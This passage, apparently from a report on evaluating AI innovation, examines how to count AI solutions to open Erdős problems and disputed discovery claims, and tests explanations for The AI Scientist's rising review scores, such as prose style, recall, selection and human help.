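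A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

The fixed budget affected even this small count. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software charged its work at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, about half the real ones. Astra's unsuccessful attempts therefore cost $545 to $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and removed from the count a third solution, which had cost $405. The correction is imperfect because the software had also showed Astra too high a remaining budget, and the model might have worked differently with the right figure.

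Epoch AI also gave Astra more attempts outside the scored run, with larger budgets and different set-ups. Counting every attempt, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures.

| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers whose selections all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Colouring graphs that are nearly two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
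| 126 | Prime factors of the sums of pairs of numbers | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees contained in graphs with many edges | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How many edges a graph can have while avoiding a smaller graph | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All these attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. The scored run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solved problem. On 56 of the other 63 conjectures, Astra completed two to five attempts each without success. Astra solved five problems in total, but only the two solved in the scored run are comparable with the other models' zeros, because those models had a single attempt at each problem.

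### What two successes out of 68 establish

Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 2.9 percent. If we treat the problems as a sample of similar ones, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 0.4 to 10 percent. For a model that solved none, the interval runs from 0 to about 5 percent, so the two overlap a lot.

Since all the models attempted the same problems, a paired test is more suitable. It uses only the problems that one model solved and the other did not. If the two models were equally able, each of those problems would be equally likely to go to either model, like a coin toss. When one model wins all *k* of them:

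p = 2 × (1/2)^*k*

The factor of 2 is there because either model could win all *k* problems. Here *k* is 2, so p = 0.5. If two equally able models differed on only two problems, one of them would win both half the time. Winning all five of five problems would give a p-value of 0.06, and it takes six to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

In a hypothetical example, model A can solve 3 percent of such problems, and model B can solve those plus another 7 percent. With 68 problems, the team would detect the difference only about one time in three. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it, they would need about 110 problems. At $300 per attempt, testing both models would cost $66,000.

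These calculations are slightly optimistic because the 68 conjectures are not fully independent. Three are competing answers to the same question about colouring the plane, so at most one can be true. Seven concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairs all have different sums, and one insight could conceivably settle several of them.

The paired test leaves out evidence from repeated attempts. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, always for under $300, so its two scored successes were probably not luck. Giving the other models several more attempts at these two problems would be an inexpensive next step. If they kept failing, Astra's advantage on these problems would be fairly certain. That result would not establish an advantage on other problems, because the researchers would have chosen these two knowing that Astra had solved them.

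The proofs don't depend on the success rate. Problem 1, which dates from 1931, is to find how small the largest of *n* whole numbers can be if no two different selections from them have the same sum. The powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) work, and the largest of them is half of 2^*n*. Mathematicians had found sets whose largest number is about 0.22 × 2^*n*. Erdős conjectured that the largest number could never go below some fixed fraction of 2^*n*, but Astra proved that there is no such limit.

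For problem 126, Astra produced three proofs that look distinct to Bloom. All three are short and use elementary methods. Bloom and Adamczewski caution that mathematicians have not yet properly digested any of the solutions, and that a small change to a known method may be enough to solve even a famous problem. The five results are new and correct, but experts will need longer to establish how new the ideas behind them are.

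A fixed list also becomes less useful as its problems are solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved by 29 October 2026, counting solutions from all sources. Later models may learn these solutions in training. Epoch AI suggests leaving out any problem solved before a model's training ended and comparing all models on the rest. This stops a model from scoring by memory, but it biases the comparison against Astra. For a model trained after October, the omitted problems would include all five that Astra solved, so Astra would score zero. A newer model that was no better could then appear to be an improvement by solving one of the remaining problems. A fair comparison would need a fresh list of open problems, with both models attempting all of them.

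### "Open" problems with published solutions

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom objected that "open" on his website meant only that he did not know of a solution, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, and Weil's post was later deleted. The next month, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) listed ten problems for which the model had located published solutions. Finding them was useful because mathematicians had been wasting effort on problems that others had already solved, but none of the ten should be counted as a new solution.

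Rediscovery is harder to notice when a model writes its own proof. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several Erdős problems, and another AI system formalised the proofs in Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives problem 397 as an example that already had a solution, since it had appeared in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Problem 728 was open, but it was minor and could be solved with known methods.

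In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Feng, Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a system on 700 problems that Bloom's website listed as open, and reported results on 13. Five seemed to be new, and the other eight already had solutions in the literature. Without the literature search, all 13 would have been counted as new. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard.

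Even the number of problems can be ambiguous. A Google DeepMind system resolved nine of 353 formal statements, which IO+ reported as nine solved Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that the nine statements belong to seven problems, and that the system unambiguously resolved only four of these. For some of the others, it settled only certain parts or a variant of the question. Anyone counting solved problems should therefore state in advance whether the unit is a problem, part of a problem or a formal statement.

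### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

OpenAI gave the number of problems, which most announcements leave out, but the 9 percent obtained by dividing 372 by 4,000 is not a success rate. This is because a family can contain several consequences or alternative proofs of one result, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes, and because OpenAI chose which results to include. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to also publish the problems its model failed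 to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Other researchers could then see whether the failures were mostly on the harder problems, and test other models on the same list.

Verification is also incomplete. By late November 2026, about 42 percent of the main results had a formal proof in Lean. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 more. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction that the other two relied on. Kevin Buzzard, of Imperial College London, looked at 30 number theory manuscripts and considered only seven relevant. Sutherland expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors that may be serious.

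The figure of 722 therefore counts both checked and unchecked proofs, and both main and side results. Bloom's list is a better test of the release because he had fixed it two months earlier, without knowing what OpenAI's model would solve. Epoch AI reports that the release solved many of his 68 conjectures at once. This is much stronger evidence than the number of manuscripts, although it doesn't show how the model would have done with one attempt and $300 per problem.

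### The disputed enzyme system

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude agents had discovered a new enzyme system in the DNA of viruses. The company's biologists had asked for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents searched a huge database for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them down to the 20 most compelling. One agent found a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase.

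Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. The group had not published its findings but had shared the key ones with Claude while using it for coding and writing. Mestre said Anthropic might have trained later models on this information. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

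Novelty depends on published work, so the Copenhagen group's unpublished findings would not make Anthropic's result less novel. They would mean that the result was not historically new in Boden's sense, since people had already reached it. Neither point establishes whether Claude worked out the pattern independently. Dated drafts from Copenhagen could show who found it earlier, and an outside search of Claude's training data could show whether it contained the pattern.

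Some biologists also doubted that the finding was a discovery. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), one argued in a widely shared post that spotting an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. As of early October 2026, Anthropic had not determined what the sequences do or published the work in a peer-reviewed journal. A careful count would list the system as a candidate until another laboratory confirms what it does. It would also list the lab's other searches, because one success does not show how often its agents find anything.

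### Rules for credit and importance

Each entry in a count should be labeled as a new solution, a rediscovery, a solution the model found in a paper, or an answer to only part of the problem. The main total should include only new, complete solutions to the listed problems.

The team should also record who chose the problem, wrote the prompt, gave hints, selected the output, repaired the proof and wrote it up. It could reasonably call a solution autonomous only if nobody gave the model mathematical help between the original prompt and the finished proof. Later editing for readability, which OpenAI's manuscript on the Riemann zeta function received, would not change that label.

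Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an independent advisory group of mathematicians has asked AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing used. OpenAI says that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it released neither the prompts nor the computing time for each problem. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland's advice to treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

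Human solutions need the same record because a growing share of mathematics preprints disclose help from AI. A list that labels each solution either "human" or "AI" would misclassify many that involved both.

Credit can also go to the wrong model. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* describes how a mathematician got GPT-5.5 Pro, which was already available, to reproduce the result. The mathematician already knew the conjecture was false, which may have made the task easier. Still, part of the advance may have come from asking the question and searching long enough. Before crediting a success to a new model generation, the team should give older models the same problem with the same budget, preferably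 before anyone announces the answer.

The age of a problem is a poor measure of its importance. For *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI chose problems with no progress on the main result for at least a decade. A problem can meet that condition because many experts tried and failed to solve it or because nobody worked on it. The number of papers containing partial results is a better guide, and a panel of specialists is better still. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes several tiers of significance for another set of unsolved problems, based on mathematicians' opinions. The team should report a separate count for each tier, because ten minor results would outweigh one major one in a single total.

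### What a count leaves out

A fixed list of problems tests whether a model can answer questions, but not whether it can find good ones. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom cite, says that discovering the statements of crucial lemmas (intermediate results used to prove larger ones) is often much harder than proving them. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had posed some of the questions in OpenAI's release itself, because certain questions were very specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this. Even if the mathematicians are right, a count of solutions would not show whether the questions were worth asking, and the team would need expert ratings again.

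The requirement for formal proofs can also hide successes. The written disproof of the unit-distance conjecture took 18 pages, while a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the paper could cite. A model might find a proof like this but use up its budget before formalising it. Models that scored zero on FrontierMath Erdős may therefore still have found correct arguments.

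Referees can assess ordinary written proofs. In the second round of First Proof, a test that uses problems with unpublished solutions, thirty experts reviewed 39 submissions from four AI systems. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system's submission passed. The referees could also judge novelty and the accuracy of citations, which Lean cannot do, but experts have to repeat the work for every new system.

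In experimental fields, the team can still fix the questions in advance, but it also has to fix the test that would settle each one. For the lettuce example, the question might be which treatment costing under a cent per head adds two days of shelf life. A laboratory that doesn't know which model proposed which treatment would run the same trial on all of them, and a second laboratory would repeat any trial that succeeded. The count would depend little on opinion, but it would take months or years.

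As with matches in later papers, the team should compare models at the same age. Suppose laboratories have confirmed four of model A's 40 proposals after two years and two of model B's 40 after six months. If only one of model A's proposals had been confirmed at six months, model B is ahead at the same age, even though model A has more confirmations in total. A difference of one confirmation is still far too small to establish that model B is better.

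## Finding out why a score rose

If one panel rates the ideas of models A and B together and still prefers B's, drift cannot explain the gain. Model B may produce more original ideas. It may also write better, have memorized more recent papers, match reviewers' tastes more closely, pick its best work from more attempts or get more help from people. The team can test for each explanation because each leaves different signs in the data.

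The best-known series of rising scores comes from The AI Scientist. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (*Nature*, March 2026) plots the scores of the system's papers against the release date of the underlying model and shows that they rise. It says this "strongly implies" that future versions will be substantially more capable.

### How The AI Scientist's papers got their scores

The template-based version of The AI Scientist starts from working code that people supply and runs up to five planned experiments in order. The template-free version writes its own code and tries many variants of an experiment in parallel. It repairs some of the variants that crash and builds on those that a language model judges most promising.

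A model judge, the Automated Reviewer, scores the finished papers. It is OpenAI's o4-mini with the NeurIPS conference's reviewing guidelines. It writes five independent reviews of each paper, scoring soundness, presentation, contribution and overall quality. The same model then takes the role of area chair, the person who weighs the reviews at a conference, and combines the five into a final review with a decision to accept or reject.

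The developers compared these decisions with ICLR's own using balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. A reviewer that rejects everything therefore gets 50 percent. The Automated Reviewer reached 69 percent on papers from 2017 to 2024 and 66 percent on papers from 2025, which o4-mini could not have seen in training. As a rough human benchmark, when NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions in 2021, one committee's decisions matched the other's with a balanced accuracy of 66 percent.

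The human committee and the Automated Reviewer had similar totals but made opposite errors. The human committee accepted only 17 percent of the papers that the other committee had rejected, while the Automated Reviewer accepted 45 percent of the papers that ICLR had rejected, and 52 percent in 2025. The Automated Reviewer is therefore lenient with weak papers, and The AI Scientist's papers are weak by conference standards. The test also compared final versions of accepted papers with original submissions of rejected ones, so some of the reviewer's accuracy may come from the extra polish of the accepted papers.

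The trend uses the overall score, from 1 to 10, which measures quality rather than novelty. The contribution score is closer to novelty, but the reviewer gives it without searching the literature.

It isn't clear that the ideas changed much from model to model. In the template-free version, OpenAI's o3 normally proposes the ideas and Claude Sonnet 4 writes the code. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* presents the trend as the result of changing the model in the coding stage. The template-free experiments behind the trend also drew on the same two image collections. If every model carried out much the same ideas, the trend mostly reflects differences in execution and writing.

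### How many observations the trend contains

The graph has 13 points for 11 models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released between 2023 and 2025. Each template-free point is the average score of six papers (two write-ups of each of three ideas), and each template-based point is the average score of three. Release date accounts for about half of the variation in scores (R² = 0.517), and the reported P value is below 0.00001.

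That P value can't come from 13 observations. For a straight line fitted to *n* observations, the test statistic is:

t = √(R² × (*n* − 2) / (1 − R²))

With 13 observations, t is 3.43 and P is about 0.006. At the same R², getting P below 0.00001 requires at least 30 observations, so the test was probably run on individual papers, which are not independent observations of a trend across models. A P value of 0.006 would still be good evidence that scores rose with release date, and averages may fit the line better than single papers do. But the models come from only three companies, and a single line was fitted to results from both versions of the scaffold, so the change of scaffold could explain part of the slope.

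Sakana AI calls the result "a clear scaling law". In machine learning, a scaling law normally relates performance to a measured input such as computation. This result uses release date instead, which reflects everything that changed between models. *The AI Scientist*, from the Vector Institute, where some of the developers work, defends release date as a good proxy for capability. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show which capability raised the scores.

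### More computation and the workshop paper

Scores also rose when the model stayed the same. The developers ran the template-free version on Claude Sonnet 4 with budgets of 4, 8, 16 or 32 experimental attempts. Larger budgets gave higher average scores, all between about 3.2 and 4.0. Halfway through, the system picked its best attempt so far and built on it, so a larger budget gave it more attempts to choose from. Each average comes from 30 reviews of only six papers.

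The developers submitted three papers to an ICLR workshop that accepts 70 percent of submissions, so it would have accepted about two of three typical papers. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones. They gave the one successful paper scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45 percent. The organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it if the developers had not withdrawn it, as planned from the start. The paper shows the best the system could produce in 2025, but one result from one version cannot confirm a trend.

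### Clearer prose

A newer model may describe the same kind of idea more clearly and confidently. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) measured how much this affects model judges. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 ICLR submissions, half of them accepted and half rejected, to produce a more confident and a more cautious version of each, with the same methods and results. Six language models reviewed the versions separately and consistently favoured the confident ones. Making the English look more or less native had smaller effects, which differed between reviewers.

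The cautious versions were much further from normal writing than the confident ones. The originals contained 1.5 hedging expressions per thousand words, the confident versions 0.8 and the cautious versions 13.6. Much of the effect may therefore be a penalty for very heavy hedging, and ordinary differences between two models' prose could matter less.

In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite 600 ideas from published papers. Some versions were longer, grander or more emphatic about novelty, and others had missing support or flawed logic. Changes in style alone moved ideas into or out of the judges' top group. Judges also scored the stronger version of an idea above the weaker one in only 50.4 percent of comparisons. Ties counted as failures, so the judges may often have given both versions the same score, but style could still decide much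 of the ranking in that case.

Other evidence is mixed. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that model reviewers' scores rose with the share of a paper that a language model had polished. But in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026), a model reviewed 540 ICLR papers and did not favour AI-assisted writing among the accepted ones. It scored all kinds of papers higher than human reviewers did, and weak papers by the largest margin. *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) also found that open models inflated scores, by 3 to 5 points, and were least accurate on papers that people had rated low. Such inflation would flatten a trend by raising the scores of the weakest models' papers the most. The true rise in The AI Scientist's quality could therefore be steeper than the graph shows.

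Human raters also respond to presentation. Slides on the NeurIPS website describe a randomised experiment in which people judged the quality of peer reviews. Padding a review with useless text raised its average score from 3.73 to 4.29 on a 7-point scale.

To test whether prose affected the scores, the team should have one other model rewrite all the proposals in the same style, format and level of confidence. It should then randomly assign each rater to either the originals or the rewrites, because someone who has read both versions will remember the first. If model B's lead shrinks among the rewrites, wording accounted for part of it. The team should also choose the common format carefully, since Sternlicht and colleagues found model judges slightly less accurate with research plans than with abstracts.

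The test only works if the rewriting preserves the content. Macharla Vasu and colleagues used embeddings to compare the passages of each rewrite with the original and found average similarities of at least 0.997, where 1 is identical. They also ran an automated factual consistency check, which gave scores between 0.895 and 0.982. Such averages can miss a changed number or a lost condition. For a random sample of proposals, a specialist should therefore list the original's problem, method steps, numbers and predictions and look for each one in the rewrite.

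The Automated Reviewer's separate scores for presentation and contribution provide evidence that is easier to get. If presentation scores rose much faster than contribution scores from model to model, better writing would be a likely cause of the trend.

### Recall of later papers

If model B leads because its training data includes newer papers, the lead should be largest on topics where researchers published a lot between the two models' training cutoffs. It should shrink or disappear on topics that emerged after both cutoffs.

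The test uses topics too new for either model to have learned about, such as how to store a lettuce variety that breeders released last month. The search tool must also exclude anything published after the as-of date, or the scaffold could supply answers the model never learned. New topics have few earlier papers, which may raise both models' novelty scores, so the team should look at the difference between the scores rather than at how high either one is.

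Topics that are new to one model may be in a later model's training data. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) describes AI Idea Bench 2025, which contains 3,495 conference papers published after 10 October 2023, along with the earlier papers that inspired them. A model generates ideas from the earlier papers, and the evaluation checks how well its ideas agree with the one in the published paper. A model trained in 2025 could outscore one trained before October 2023 only because its training data included the published papers.

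The AI Scientist can write a paper on an old idea without detecting that it is old, as its developers acknowledge. They also report that a human team later developed one of the system's ideas and published it in a physics journal. That is only an anecdote, but it shows why the team measuring novelty needs to check dates before treating a resemblance as recall.

### Training on reviewers' preferences

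Developers train language models partly on ratings of their answers, and ICLR publishes its reviews, so a newer model may have learned what reviewers praise. Whatever its idea, it might add a fallback plan, name the expected comparisons and explain how the idea differs from earlier work. Some of these habits improve research, but they can raise a novelty score without making the idea newer.

If this explains the gain, model B's lead should be large on a familiar review form and much smaller on an unfamiliar one. To test this, the team needs a rubric and a panel that nobody has used in training, and should keep both private. The new rubric must still measure novelty, or the gap could shrink just because the rubric measures something else. For instance, raters could choose the more novel of two ideas and name the closest earlier paper, instead of scoring ideas from 1 to 10.

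If the judge is a model, the team should also have the same papers rated by a judge from a company with no model in the graph. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite earlier findings that judges can favour outputs from their own model family. The Automated Reviewer runs on OpenAI's o4-mini, and several of the models in the trend are also from OpenAI. The second set of ratings would cost little and would show how much the slope depends on o4-mini.

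### Selecting the best outputs

A system that generates many candidates and submits only the best gets a higher score with no change in the model. Suppose the candidates' scores follow a normal distribution. The expected score of the best one then lies above the average by this many standard deviations:

| Number of candidates | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
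| Best candidate, standard deviations above the average | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.97 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

If the standard deviation is 1.3 points, the best of 10 ideas scores 2.0 points above the average and the best of 100 scores 3.3 points above. Generating 100 ideas instead of 10 therefore adds about 1.3 points, which is more than the hypothetical 0.9-point gain between models A and B.

These figures assume that whoever selects the ideas ranks them exactly as the raters would. If the selector's scores have a correlation of *c* with the raters' scores, the expected advantage is:

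advantage = *c* × (standard deviations from the table) × (standard deviation of the scores)

When *c* is 0.3, increasing the number of candidates tenfold adds 0.38 points. Even a poor selector could therefore produce more than half of the hypothetical like-for-like gain of 0.6.

The AI Scientist's results show how large the effect can be. In one test, the template-based version wrote papers about grokking, in which a neural network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has learned its training examples. The 25 papers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged a score of 3.4, and the best scored 5. The 12 papers by GPT-4o averaged 2.67. Claude's best paper scored 1.6 points above Claude's average, more than twice the 0.73-point difference between the two models' averages.

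Those averages also leave out unfinished work. Each model had 51 ideas on the topic, and many never became papers, in GPT-4o's case partly because it struggled with the formatting language. If a newer model finishes more of its difficult projects, its average includes them, while the older model's average leaves out the ones it failed to finish. This could hide a real improvement.

To get the paper that passed workshop review, the developers chose one of 25 ideas, then one of eight experimental runs, then one of 24 write-ups. A second submission came from the same 25 ideas, and the idea for the third came from a pool of 136. The developers selected for fit with the workshop, working code and correct formatting rather than novelty, but those three qualities can raise a reviewer's score. Selection is less likely to explain the trend, because each point averages several papers instead of showing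 the best one.

The team should rate a random sample of everything each model produced, and count the failures separately. If model B leads among the selected ideas but not in the random sample, its lead comes from generating more candidates or selecting better among them. Such a lead is still useful to a laboratory that wants one good project, and choosing well is part of research.

### Human help

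People can raise a score by choosing the topic, repairing the code or rewriting the paper. The AI Scientist's developers say nobody edited its three submissions, but they changed the instructions to steer some ideas towards practical fields such as agriculture, and picked suitable datasets.

According to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, two other systems whose papers went through human review had more human help than its own. People wrote the related-work sections of papers by Carl, Autoscience's agent, and edited other parts. For Zochi, Intology's system, people steered the experiments and made the figures. This account comes from a competitor with an interest in presenting its own system as the most autonomous, but it shows that the phrase "AI-generated paper" doesn't specify how much of the work people did.

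If human help explains a gain, the outputs that received the most help should score highest, or the hours of help should rise from one model to the next. The team should log every intervention, how long it took, and what it changed. It should also rerun both models on a random sample of the topics, with nobody intervening between the first instruction and the final text. Subtracting the effect of help from the original scores wouldn't work, because later steps build on earlier ones. The gain may even grow without help, since people may have rescued more of model A's projects than of model B's.

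### Explanations, signs and tests

| Explanation | Sign in the data | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer prose | Presentation scores rise faster than contribution scores | One fixed model rewrites every output, and specialists check the content |
| Recall of later papers | The lead is largest where researchers published a lot between the two models' training cutoffs | Use topics newer than both models' training data |
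| Training on reviewers' preferences | The lead shrinks with an unfamiliar form or judge | Use a private rubric and panel that nobody has used in training |
| Selection of outputs | The lead grows with the number of candidates | Rate a random sample, and count failures |
| Human help | Scores or gains follow the hours of help | Log all help, then repeat some runs without it |

### What remains of the invented gain

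In the invented case, model B has a like-for-like gain of 0.6 over model A. Suppose the team sampled 100 ideas from each model at random, allowed no human help, and used a private form and a new panel. Prose and recall could still explain some of the gain. When all the ideas are rewritten in a uniform style, the gain falls to 0.4. Specialists then search for the source of each idea and trace 20 from each model to earlier papers. Without those ideas, the gain is 0.3.

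It would be tempting to report that prose accounts for 0.2 and reuse for 0.1, but these amounts depend on the order of the steps. The team can see this by calculating the gain for all four combinations:

| Invented gain of B over A | All ideas | Without traced ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Uniform wording | 0.4 | 0.3 |

If the team removes the traced ideas first, reuse accounts for 0.25 and prose for only 0.05. The two explanations overlap because model B was better at making old ideas sound new. In the original wording, its traced ideas scored 1.6 points higher than A's, while its other ideas scored 0.35 higher. Rewriting cut the lead among the traced ideas to 0.8 and hardly changed the rest:

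original wording: 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.6

uniform wording: 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.4

The overlap counts toward whichever step comes first. The team should either publish all four figures or average them across the two orders, which gives about 0.13 for prose and 0.18 for reuse.

Some of the removed gain may also be real. Model B's proposals may be clearer because it worked out the method in more detail, and a rewrite to a fixed length could cut the detail that made an idea new. An idea that specialists trace to an earlier paper may still add something new to that paper, which is lost when the whole idea is dropped. Specialists should reread the ideas whose scores fell the most and write down what the rewrite or the removal lost. They may also have missed some sources, so the true gain could be smaller than 0.3 as well as larger.

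Dropping the traced ideas also hides how often each model reuses earlier work. If the team instead gives every traced idea a score of 2, the gain in the invented example becomes 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. Now suppose specialists had traced 30 of B's ideas and 20 of A's, and the remaining ideas averaged 5.6 for B and 5.3 for A. The gain without traced ideas would still be 0.3, but B's average over all ideas would be lower than A's, 4.52 against 4.64, because B had fewer untraced ideas.

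Finally, the smaller gain is harder to distinguish from chance. With 80 untraced ideas per model and a standard deviation of 1.3, the standard error of the difference is about 0.21, so a gain of 0.3 could easily be luck. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gain of that size, the team would need about 295 untraced ideas from each model, which means collecting about 370 from each if one idea in five has a traceable source.

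## Deciding which trends would show innovative capacity

In the invented example, clearer prose and reuse of earlier papers explained half of model B's like-for-like gain, and the remaining 0.3 points might be real. But even a large and certain gain in novelty would not settle whether model B can innovate, because people disagree about what innovation requires. Some accept new combinations of known ideas, others insist on new concepts or questions, and a third group wants outsiders to have confirmed a result and used it. Each view requires different evidence, so the team has to decide which evidence would count before it sees the ratings.

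### New combinations of known ideas

The case for counting recombination as innovation starts with how human scientists work. The software writer Jon Udell, quoted by Willison (2024), holds that very few ideas or methods are genuinely new and that most creative acts recombine known ones. If a chemist can build a career on combining two known methods, it seems unfair to dismiss the same kind of work when a machine does it. Udell, however, doesn't expect language models to produce the rare genuinely new ideas, and he calls them amplifiers of human creativity, which leaves the credit with the person using them.

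The disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May 2026 is a good test of this view. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese report on a feature in *Nature*, says that Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, considers the disproof real conceptual progress because the AI introduced some small new abstractions instead of searching by brute force. Mullainathan adds that the disproof still combined ideas already in the mathematical literature. If he is right, the line between combining existing ideas and inventing new ones is not always sharp.

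Boden observed that a computer can produce new combinations endlessly, so anyone who holds this view needs evidence that a model picks combinations that work.

### New concepts and new questions

Thomas Wolf, in *The Einstein AI model* (2025), argues that the most important advances come from people who question what they have learned, such as Copernicus, who contradicted nearly everything he had been taught. Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, was an excellent student but found during his PhD that he could invent little beyond minor variations on known theories. He thinks language models have the same weakness. They fill in the gaps between things people already know, which he calls "manifold filling".

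Another of Wolf's examples, CRISPR, is less convincing. Biologists had known CRISPR as a bacterial immune system for years before Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes. That was a great discovery, but it was also a kind of recombination, because it used a known element in a new context.

Wolf concludes that tests with known answers measure the wrong skill. He considers even the most famous move by DeepMind's Go program a top student's answer to a question set by the rules, and thinks a real breakthrough would be to invent a game as good as Go. He told Fortune (2025) that the equivalent in science is asking truly original questions. He also predicted that models would soon produce at least one proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians. He said then that he would not count such a proof as a paradigm shift, so the Erdős solutions don't refute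 him.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test of this kind in February 2026. He would train a system only on knowledge from before 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would consider a system that succeeded to be AGI (artificial general intelligence).

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind explains why he expects language models to fail such a test. He distinguishes between deduction (applying a rule to a case), induction (inferring a rule from many cases) and abduction (proposing a new explanation). Einstein had too few observations to reach general relativity by induction, and he couldn't have deduced its axioms because deduction starts from axioms. That leaves abduction, and Zahavy argues that language models have no mechanism for the kind Einstein needed.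 He accepts that a model could plausibly derive the rest of the theory from Einstein's assumptions and, as The Decoder reports, that models can pick the best explanation from a known set, as a doctor does with symptoms. He doubts only that they can invent a cause that nobody has yet put into words.

The historical part of this argument is stronger than the part about machines. Developers train language models to predict text, but that doesn't establish which kinds of reasoning a trained model can do. General relativity is also an extreme case of innovation. Wolf estimates that paradigm shifts happen once or twice a year across all of science, so a definition of innovation that required one would exclude almost every working scientist.

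### Models trained only on old texts

Several researchers have begun to build the kind of model that Hassabis's test needs. Telling a current model to forget what happened after 1911 isn't enough. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when it is only causally connected to the question.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on texts from before 1900, then described to it observations that physicists of the time could have made, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. According to 张, the model once proposed that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of photons. But it mostly failed, even though Hla also gave it the thought experiment about a lift that had helped Einstein towards general relativity. It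 tended to imitate the language of old physics without grasping how the phenomena were related. The answer about pulses is weak evidence of insight, because a reader who already knows about photons can pick it out from many wrong answers.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model, trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1931. They suggest testing whether it can arrive at later inventions such as the helicopter. In a more modest first test, they showed the model a few programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked it to write new ones. All its correct programs were either one line long or small changes to the examples. In the best case, it turned a program that encoded text with a cipher into one that decoded it, by changing a plus sign to a minus.

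Later knowledge also leaked into the training text through wrongly dated documents and modern footnotes. Despite a filter, the model has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. A successful rediscovery might therefore come from leaked text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test for leaks that uses 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. Researchers measure the probability that a model assigns to a description of each event, and check whether it can answer questions about the events. Without leaks, the model should assign lower probabilities to descriptions of events after the cutoff and be unable to answer questions about them. The test can detect widespread leakage, but the selection favours events that a modern model can recall, and the test could easily miss a single footnote about relativity.

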